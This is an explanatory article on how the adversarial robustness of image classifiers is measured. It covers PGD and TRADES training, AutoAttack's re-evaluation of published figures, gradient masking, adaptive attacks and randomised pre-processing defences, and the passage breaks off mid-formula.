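# Invariance tests and attack-based robust accuracy for robustly trained image classifiers

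## What robust accuracy measures and what invariance means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody has altered its input to mislead it. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are programs, almost always neural networks, that give an image one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has changed their pixels within a small fixed limit. Invariance tests measure a related property. Some check whether a classifier keeps its answer when an image changes but its meaning doesn't, as when a photograph of a dog is tilted by a few degrees. Others check whether the answer changes when the meaning does.

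Robust accuracy requires invariance, but only to one narrow class of changes. Whether high robust accuracy also brings broader invariance depends on exactly what it measures.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually put on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Successive layers of the network turn these numbers into an internal representation, from which the last layer computes one score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. A network with ordinary training can misclassify an image it had classified correctly after a change that no person would notice.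 The altered image is called an adversarial example.

### Attack and training inside the ℓ∞ ball

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the changes an attacker may make to an image. The most common threat model limits the change to each pixel value separately. If x is the image and δ is the change, the ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The images the attacker can reach form the ℓ∞ ball around x, which is shaped like a box. With only two pixel values, it is a square with sides of length 2ε. The attacker may change all 3,072 pixel values by ε at once.

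The limit, ε, has to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the image shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These thresholds came from earlier work and were meant to keep the true label the same under every allowed change. The calculation of robust accuracy assumes that they do, without checking.

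Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a robust classifier as one problem nested in another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed change that raises the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training is the practical version, in which the network trains on images that an attack has perturbed using its current parameters.

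No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the ball and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the ε limit. For CIFAR-10, training used seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

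Adversarial training compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, took a different route, which starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Robust error, the share of images on which some allowed change produces a mistake, is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share that the classifier gets wrong before anybody touches them. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where the prediction flips. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

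L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

In this formula, f(x) is the list of label probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and allowed other losses in the second term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the form that uses the KL divergence.

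That second term does not contain the correct label y. It penalizes any change in the output inside the ball, whether or not the output was right to begin with, so it is purely an invariance penalty. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) accordingly classes TRADES as an "invariance regularization" method. Zhang and colleagues noted that the term therefore also works on images without labels. The divergence is at its minimum at x′ = x, where its gradient vanishes, so the algorithm adds a little random noise before the attack's first step. Without the noise, the search would never move.

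### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it would require ruling out a mistake anywhere in a 3,072-dimensional box of perturbations. Croce and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard for such boxes, even with single-layer networks. Researchers instead publish measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacks they ran.

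Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack on an image finds a perturbation inside the ball that causes a mistake, which proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed such a perturbation. Running another attack on the images that withstood the first one can therefore lower the measured figure but never raise it. Certification methods prove for some images that no allowed change causes a mistake, which gives a lower bound, often a very loose one.

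Mądry and colleagues showed how loose the upper bound can be when they attacked the same networks with more computation and measured lower accuracy. Their adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with twenty.

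Other attacks give far bigger differences. Zhang and colleagues tested two TRADES networks, one with a light penalty and one with a heavier one, on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.031. L-BFGS, C&W, DeepFool and MI-FGSM are other published gradient-based attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy, light penalty (1/λ = 1) | Accuracy, heavier penalty (1/λ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
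| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

In the table, the lightly penalised network looks more robust than the other under L-BFGS, but scores more than seven points lower under PGD. A weak attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as overstate their robustness. Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. C&W barely lowers the accuracy of either network in the table, whereas Mądry and colleagues, who optimised the C&W loss with PGD, reduced the accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 46.8%.

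They justified trusting PGD by running it from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to a model with gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the mistakes the attack is meant to find. PGD can then fail on nearly every image even though the model has little true robustness.

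Reasoning alone can sometimes show that a reported robust accuracy is too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against a one-step attack at an ε of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and the label the classifier gives that grey image is correct for at most one class.

### The price in clean accuracy

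Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. In slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Waseda and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a network of moderate size. Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.17% to 82.45% and raised robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack, from 0.00% to 50.04%. They did not say on the slides which attack they used.

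In the paper, Waseda and colleagues used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, with an ε of 8/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 83.77% clean and 42.42% robust accuracy, and the TRADES version reached 81.25% and 48.54%. The clean figures also differ from those on the slides, so the numbers evidently belong to different trained networks, and the gap between 50.04% on the slides and 42.42% in the paper doesn't measure how much stronger AutoAttack is. A third network in the paper, with 82.93% clean accuracy, gives a better indication, since it scored 48.89% under 20-step PGD and 46.50% under AutoAttack.

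The weight on the penalty in TRADES, 1/λ, controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. They attribute the smaller drop to MNIST being an easier task, which seems right, so the amount of clean accuracy lost to invariance inside the perturbation ball depends on the data as much as on the method.

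### Measures of invariance

An output or internal representation is invariant if it stays the same under a stated set of input changes. An image counts towards true robust accuracy if the model's prediction is correct and invariant over the ℓ∞ ball around the image. The boundary error of Zhang and colleagues is the share of images on which the prediction is correct but not invariant over that ball.

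A small rotation, by contrast, can change individual pixel values by much more than 8/255, because bright edges move onto pixels that were dark, so such changes need separate measures. The rate of invariance is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same under a transformation, whether or not that label is correct. Worst-case transformation accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every transformation in a stated set. For CIFAR-10, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) uses rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction.

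Average accuracy over a set of transformations does not determine worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images at each of ten angles. Its worst-case accuracy over the ten angles is 90% if the same tenth of the images fails every time, but zero if a different tenth fails at each angle.

Three numbers completely describe a rotation and shift, which isn't true of pixel changes, so a computer can try a grid of combinations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) calls the resulting accuracy "grid accuracy". A less thorough search can miss harmful transformations, so the measured accuracy is again only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a gradient attack on a pose-estimation system did no better than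 random trials at finding harmful camera rolls, while an optimiser that searched the whole range found worse angles at every limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

A network's internal features can change even when its predicted label stays the same, so the invariance of representations has to be measured separately. On CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues compared the second-to-last-layer features of clean and attacked images using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the two feature vectors point in the same direction. TRADES scored 0.9693 and plain adversarial training 0.9423. LBGAT, which trains the network to match the outputs of a separate teacher network, had the lowest similarity (0.9236) but the highest accuracy of the three, both on clean images (85.50%) and under AutoAttack (49.26%).

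The limiting case is a classifier that labels every image "frog". Its rate of invariance is 100% under any transformation, and no attack can change its output. But on ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy, true robust accuracy and worst-case transformation accuracy are all 10%, which is no better than chance.

Robust training can push a classifier towards predicting the same class for every input. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training ended up doing this, although the same networks could learn the task from unperturbed images. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the label alternates along a line at intervals of length ε. The most accurate classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation of size ε can move any point to one with the other label. Always predicting "positive" gives 50% for both, which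 is the lowest possible robust error. TRADES tends to that constant classifier as the weight on its robustness penalty grows without limit.

The frog classifier is an extreme case of excessive invariance, which means keeping the same output when the oracle label has changed. The oracle label is the one competent people would give an input, whether or not it has been altered. Ordinary accuracy reveals the frog classifier's failure because the test set contains other animals. Robust accuracy can miss milder cases because it scores each perturbed image against the original image's label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the conflict between invariance and sensitivity.

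### A classifier with two pixels

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how these properties differ. Each image has two pixels, left and right. The classifier multiplies them by the weights w = (1, −2) and adds the results to get a score, with no bias term. A positive score means label A, and a negative score means label B. The image x = (0.6, 0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it gets label A.

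The most damaging ℓ∞ change lowers the left pixel by ε and raises the right pixel by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. This is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, so the upper-bound problem does not arise. At ε = 0.1 the score falls to 0.1 and the prediction stays the same. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and at ε = 0.15 it is −0.05 and the prediction has changed.

Swapping the two pixels changes the image to (0.1, 0.6) and the score to 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, so the label flips to B. Robustness at ε = 0.1 does not bring invariance to the swap, because the swap moves each pixel by 0.5, five times the allowance. Changing the weights does not help much. Weights with opposite signs give the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) different labels, while weights with the same sign give every image that is not entirely black the same label, as the frog classifier does.

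Whether the flip is a mistake depends on what the labels mean. If they describe something the swap doesn't change, such as total brightness, the classifier should have kept its prediction. If A means "the left pixel is brighter" and B means "the right pixel is brighter", the classifier was right to change it.

On this second reading, robust accuracy counts a fault in the classifier as a success. The image (0.3, 0.4) has a score of −0.5 and correctly gets label B. At ε = 0.1, the most damaging change produces (0.4, 0.3), which has a score of −0.2. The prediction is still B, so the image counts as a robust success, even though the left pixel is now the brighter one.

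A published robust accuracy therefore does not establish whether a classifier's output stays fixed when it should, whether its representation does, or whether its output changes when it should.

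## PGD results re-tested with a set of stronger attacks

Attacks can only overestimate a model's robust accuracy, so researchers who test their own model with a weak attack will publish too high a figure, often without knowing it. To measure how far published figures were off, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, which they had designed for the purpose, on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others with the code released for each paper.

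Of these classifiers, 49 always give the same output for the same image. The rest contain a random component and are covered in the next section. For 48 of the 49, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one. The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its tables contain only one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight of those. Most of the original evaluations had used PGD or a weaker attack.

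### How PGD misses mistakes

PGD's success depends on its fixed step size. With a step of ε/100, forty steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.4ε, so the attack searches only a small region around its starting point. With a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, every step moves each value to its upper or lower limit, and the attack jumps between corners without settling. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on the 43 networks with ℓ∞ training and found that the best choice varied by network. The 2ε step did badly on most of them. It worked best on a few where the gradient carried little useful information, probably because PGD with such a long step amounts to a random search.

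Running PGD for more iterations does not make up for a badly chosen step size. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step was extremely small, and extremely small steps gave no better final result. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong. Restarts from new random points do help, since they search other parts of the ball, but they take a lot of computation. The only published figure that AutoAttack did not lower was 52.81%, for a network by Qin and colleagues, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack. The published figure came from a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts.

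The choice of loss can do much more damage. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. If z_i is the logit for label i, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all wrong labels i.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with weight p_y − 1 for the correct label and p_i for each wrong one. When the network assigns the correct label a probability p_y close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight is close to 0.

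Suppose a network with four labels gives an image the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the first label is correct. Multiplying all the network's logits by 10 or 100 greatly changes the weights but doesn't change the prediction on any image, because the largest logit stays the largest.

| Logits | Weight on the correct label | Largest weight on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| 40, 20, 10, 0 | −0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
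| 400, 200, 100, 0 | about −10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers typically run these networks in single precision, where numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. With logits of 40, 20, 10 and 0, p_y rounds to exactly 1, and the correct label's term in the gradient becomes zero. With logits ten times larger than these, the remaining weights are too small for the format to represent, so they become zero as well. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started, although the network still misclassifies exactly the same points in the ball.

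Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). When they ran 100 steps of PGD on it, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient, and robust accuracy under the same attack was then much lower.

Besides large logits, gradient masking can come from a network whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, because the gradient at one point doesn't reflect a jump nearby. Training can also produce masking by accident. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. By the end of training, the network classified 75.43% of clean images correctly and 94.22% of images altered by FGSM, so the attack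 corrected more mistakes than it caused. Accuracy was 1.62% under 40 steps of PGD and 0.00% under the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack removes the settings that a user could get wrong. Its simplest component is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD searches widely at first, with a step size of 2ε, and more locally when progress slows. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

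A second version of Auto-PGD replaces the cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. In its basic form, this is

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. For 400, 200, 100 and 0, it is −200/300, the same value. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. The rescaled network therefore has the same DLR loss and gradient as the original at every point of the ball. The loss is negative as long as the prediction is correct and becomes positive only when a wrong label has a larger logit than the correct one.

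An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, uses only the numerator. It is also positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, but it scales with the logits, going from −2 to −200 in the example. Croce and Hein found it up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to bring about one particular wrong label t:

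Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − mean of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

The denominator had to change because of targets like the third label in the example. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1), which stays at −1 as long as the order of the logits doesn't change, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. With the new denominator, the loss is −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and it changes with the logits.

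The attack targets one wrong label at a time and runs once for each of the nine with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong label. This targeted form was stronger than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On a network by Kim and Wang (2020), accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted form and 35.93% under the targeted form.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, while Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct label and one chosen wrong label as a flat surface, uses it to find a nearby point on the other side, and repeats the process. An attempt succeeds if the resulting change is no larger than ε. FAB also runs against nine wrong labels. It needs gradients of the logits rather than of the cross-entropy, and it still works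 on some networks with gradient masking.

Square Attack needs no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and uses the network's output scores to keep only those that bring the network closer to a mistake. This makes it the slowest attack on a network whose output changes smoothly with the input, but it is sometimes the only attack that works when the output changes abruptly.

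AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Average results over the 43 ℓ∞ networks suggest that the new loss strengthens the attack more than the automatic step size does. The best version of ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 54.84% accuracy on average. Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically, left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with the new untargeted DLR loss.

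### What happened to the published figures

Five CIFAR-10 networks show the range of outcomes. Mądry and colleagues used plain adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues trained the heavily penalised TRADES network. The network by Atzmon and colleagues is the one with the vanishing gradients. Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to map each image close to a fixed prototype for its class. Xiao and colleagues (2020) built theirs from "k-winners-take-all" units, which pass on only the largest values in a layer and so make the output jump. The limit ε is 8/255 for the networks of Mądry and Pang and an almost identical 0.031 for the others.

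| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
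| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

For the networks of Mądry and Zhang, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within about two points of each other, and Square Attack is weaker. Robust accuracy under all four attacks combined is about three points below the published PGD figure, so PGD had overestimated the robustness of these networks, but not by much.

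Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss leaves the network by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy, which on its own would make it easily the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study. With the DLR loss, the same attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy by 54 points more than Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Gradient masking is the likely reason, since an attack with less information should not be more effective by that much. A second network from the same paper, presumably the one that also had adversarial training, kept 43.48% accuracy, compared with a published 55.0%.

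On the network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no mistakes and Square Attack was the strongest component. Accuracy under the combined attacks was 18.50%, lower than under any single attack, because some attacks broke images that others had missed. This figure still overestimated the network's robustness, since accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 attempts and ten restarts.

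Corrections of this size change the ranking of the methods. Among the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the highest published robust accuracy was 68.7%, for a network by Zhang and Xu (2020). AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, below that of plain adversarial training. Seven of the 25 networks in that group had higher published accuracy than the Mądry network but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The five networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack were within five points of their published figures, and all used some variation of adversarial training.

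None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. Targeted DLR was the most dependable, finding a lower robust accuracy than the published figure on 45 of the 49 networks and never falling more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gap behind the best attack was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack. Yet Square Attack matched or beat the other three on all nine MNIST networks.

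### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack is the same program for every network. This makes its results comparable but also limits it, because its designers fixed it before they saw newer defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends adaptive attacks, which are constructed after the designers have completely specified the defence. An adaptive attack can use everything known about how the defence works and is constrained only by the threat model. If the designers then modify the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper compares evaluation with an adaptive attack to the evaluation of an ordinary model on test data, which is only meaningful if nobody adjusts the model afterwards.

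In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the researchers who proposed those defences had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Some attack strategies worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence.

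In practice, this is compatible with the position of Croce and Hein, although they blamed hand-tuning for many of the bad evaluations and wanted to remove it. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and explicitly not as the ultimate attack. Their results justify the minimum, since it would have improved nearly every evaluation they looked at. But AutoAttack is not sufficient on its own, because with its fixed budget it still overstated the robust accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network by roughly ten points.

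### Planting a mistake for the attack to find

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) give a direct test of whether an attack is too weak for the network it is meant to evaluate. They modify the network so that it is certain to misclassify some point in the ball around the image, then check whether the attack finds such a point.

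The test replaces only the network's last layer. For one test image, it draws random points well inside the ball and others exactly at distance ε. It runs them all through the unchanged layers and trains a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the outer points another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each outer point is an adversarial example, since it lies within the allowed distance and gets a different label from the original image. Otherwise, the test skips the image. The test also keeps the new layer's logits in the same range as the old layer's, so that if very large logits weaken an attack on the original network, they weaken it here too.

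The researchers then run the original attack on the modified network. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds a mistake, and Zimmermann and colleagues required at least 0.95. They also ran a random search with about as many attempts. If random search does equally well, the planted mistakes were too easy to find and a high score means little. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding outer points makes it easier. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that success rate fails the test.

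Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences against ℓ∞ attacks, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One was by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), whose attack scored 0.04, meaning that it missed 96% of the mistakes that were certain to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they froze those statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

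The second newly broken defence, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack therefore has to fool the classifier and escape the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test, one in which the planted mistakes escape the detector and one in which the attack has to find mistakes that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An adaptive attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

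Two bad evaluations passed the test. One, by Sen and colleagues, used a sound attack but directed it away from the network's own prediction instead of from the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test cannot detect this because its modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than three quarters of the time, so the test was too easy.

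For two of the thirteen defences, by Mustafa and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu, the improved attack was a component of AutoAttack. It drastically lowered the measured accuracy but still failed the test. The 36.45% accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for Zhang and Xu's network may therefore also be too high.

All thirteen defences were much weaker than originally reported, so the eleven failures indicate how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, because an attack can find planted mistakes in a modified network and still miss natural ones in the original.

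### Newer attacks and the RobustBench ranking

Robey and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy has a more fundamental problem than rounding. The error on each image is either 0 or 1, so training needs a smooth substitute. The cross-entropy works because it is an upper bound on the error, so pushing it down forces the error down. An attacker, however, tries to increase the cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error will rise.

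Their example has ten labels and two points that an attack can reach. At point A, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. At point B, it gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51. The network misclassifies only B, but the cross-entropy is higher at A (−log 0.11, or 2.21) than at B (−log 0.49, or 0.71), so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select A. An attack that checks the prediction at every step might still find the mistake if it passed through B, but maximising the loss would not direct it there.

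As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong label, it looks for the change to the image that maximises that label's logit minus the correct label's logit, then keeps the change with the largest difference. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising the error. If the largest possible difference is positive, the change causes a mistake; otherwise, no change in the ball does. The proof assumes that the search finds the true maximum. Gradient steps on a neural network cannot guarantee this, so BETA still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

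On nine of the top networks from *RobustBench*, BETA with 30 steps per label left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than the full AutoAttack ensemble did. Targeted Auto-PGD with the same number of steps was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine. The theory behind BETA explains well why attacks that target one wrong label at a time are so effective, but it has not led to a stronger attack.

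The gain from training with BETA is similarly modest. Networks trained against PGD often lose robust accuracy late in training, which researchers call robust overfitting. BETA removes most of this decline but does not raise the best robust accuracy. Measured by Auto-PGD, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of PGD fell from 44.36% at its best to 42.62% at the end of training, while that of one trained with ten steps of BETA fell from 44.32% to 44.12%.

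Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to measuring robust accuracy at a single ε. They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. If the attack records that change for every image, one run gives a curve of robust accuracy at every ε. They selected combinations of these attacks on 17 networks, within limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, and tested them on 13 others.

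Over the whole curve, the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks for ℓ∞ perturbations. At the standard ε, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The new ensembles also cannot replace AutoAttack for testing unusual defences, because all their attacks rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not faithfully test networks with gradient masking.

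The curves show changes in ranking that a leaderboard with a fixed ε cannot. Ten ImageNet networks were ranked by AutoAttack at a series of ε values, and every network moved by at least two places. Some of this movement is unsurprising, since a network's accuracy can collapse at an ε larger than the one it was trained for. Curves also need careful interpretation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports that two adversarially trained versions of one small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, had similar loss curves under PGD but very different robust accuracies. However, the loss curves come from ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were also close (72.98% and 75.26%), and the large difference in accuracy appears only at ε = 0.2.

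*RobustBench* still follows the older practice of ranking networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, at one fixed ε for each kind of perturbation. Accuracy under this attack has improved since 2020. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's study, by Carmon and colleagues, kept 59.53% accuracy. By the time Robey and colleagues tested BETA, a network of the same architecture by Wang and colleagues (2023) kept 67.31%, and a larger one kept 70.69%. BETA came within a fraction of a point of these figures, which is some reason to think they are close to the networks' true robust accuracy. It isn't proof, because BETA and the strongest parts of AutoAttack are closely related and may miss the same mistakes.

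A stronger ℓ∞ attack corrects the estimate of robustness inside the ℓ∞ ball, but even an exact figure would not measure robustness to changes outside it, such as a small rotation. Scionis and colleagues tested another network by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it kept 67.8% accuracy both under AutoAttack and under the largest minimum-norm ensemble. When they instead limited the sum of all the pixel changes to 12, its accuracy was 10.4%. This limit allows an attacker to turn twelve values all the way from dark to bright, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

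## Defences that randomise the input and lose robustness as they gain invariance

A few of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested contain a random component. A popular way to add randomness is a stochastic pre-processing defence, which randomly transforms each image before the network classifies it. The transformation might rotate the image, blur it or add noise. Some defences classify many randomly transformed copies of the image and take a majority vote.

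If F is the network's predicted label and t_θ is the transformation with random settings θ, the defended classifier is F_θ(x) = F(t_θ(x)). An attacker who knows the whole design still can't know which θ the program will draw at test time. PGD might compute its gradient for a rotation of 20 degrees to the left, while the finished perturbation has to work under a rotation of 50 degrees to the right. Designers hoped this mismatch would defeat the attack, and they kept adding randomness. One defence, BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), draws from 25 kinds of transformation and randomises the settings of each.

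Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that the mismatch usually gives little protection. When a defence that randomises the input does seem to protect, they attribute the effect to the network's mistakes on transformed images.

### Averaging the gradient over random draws

The standard attack on a random defence is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At each PGD step, it draws m random settings and follows the average of their gradients:

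x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(t_θj(x′)), y) ) ), with the sum over the draws j = 1 to m.

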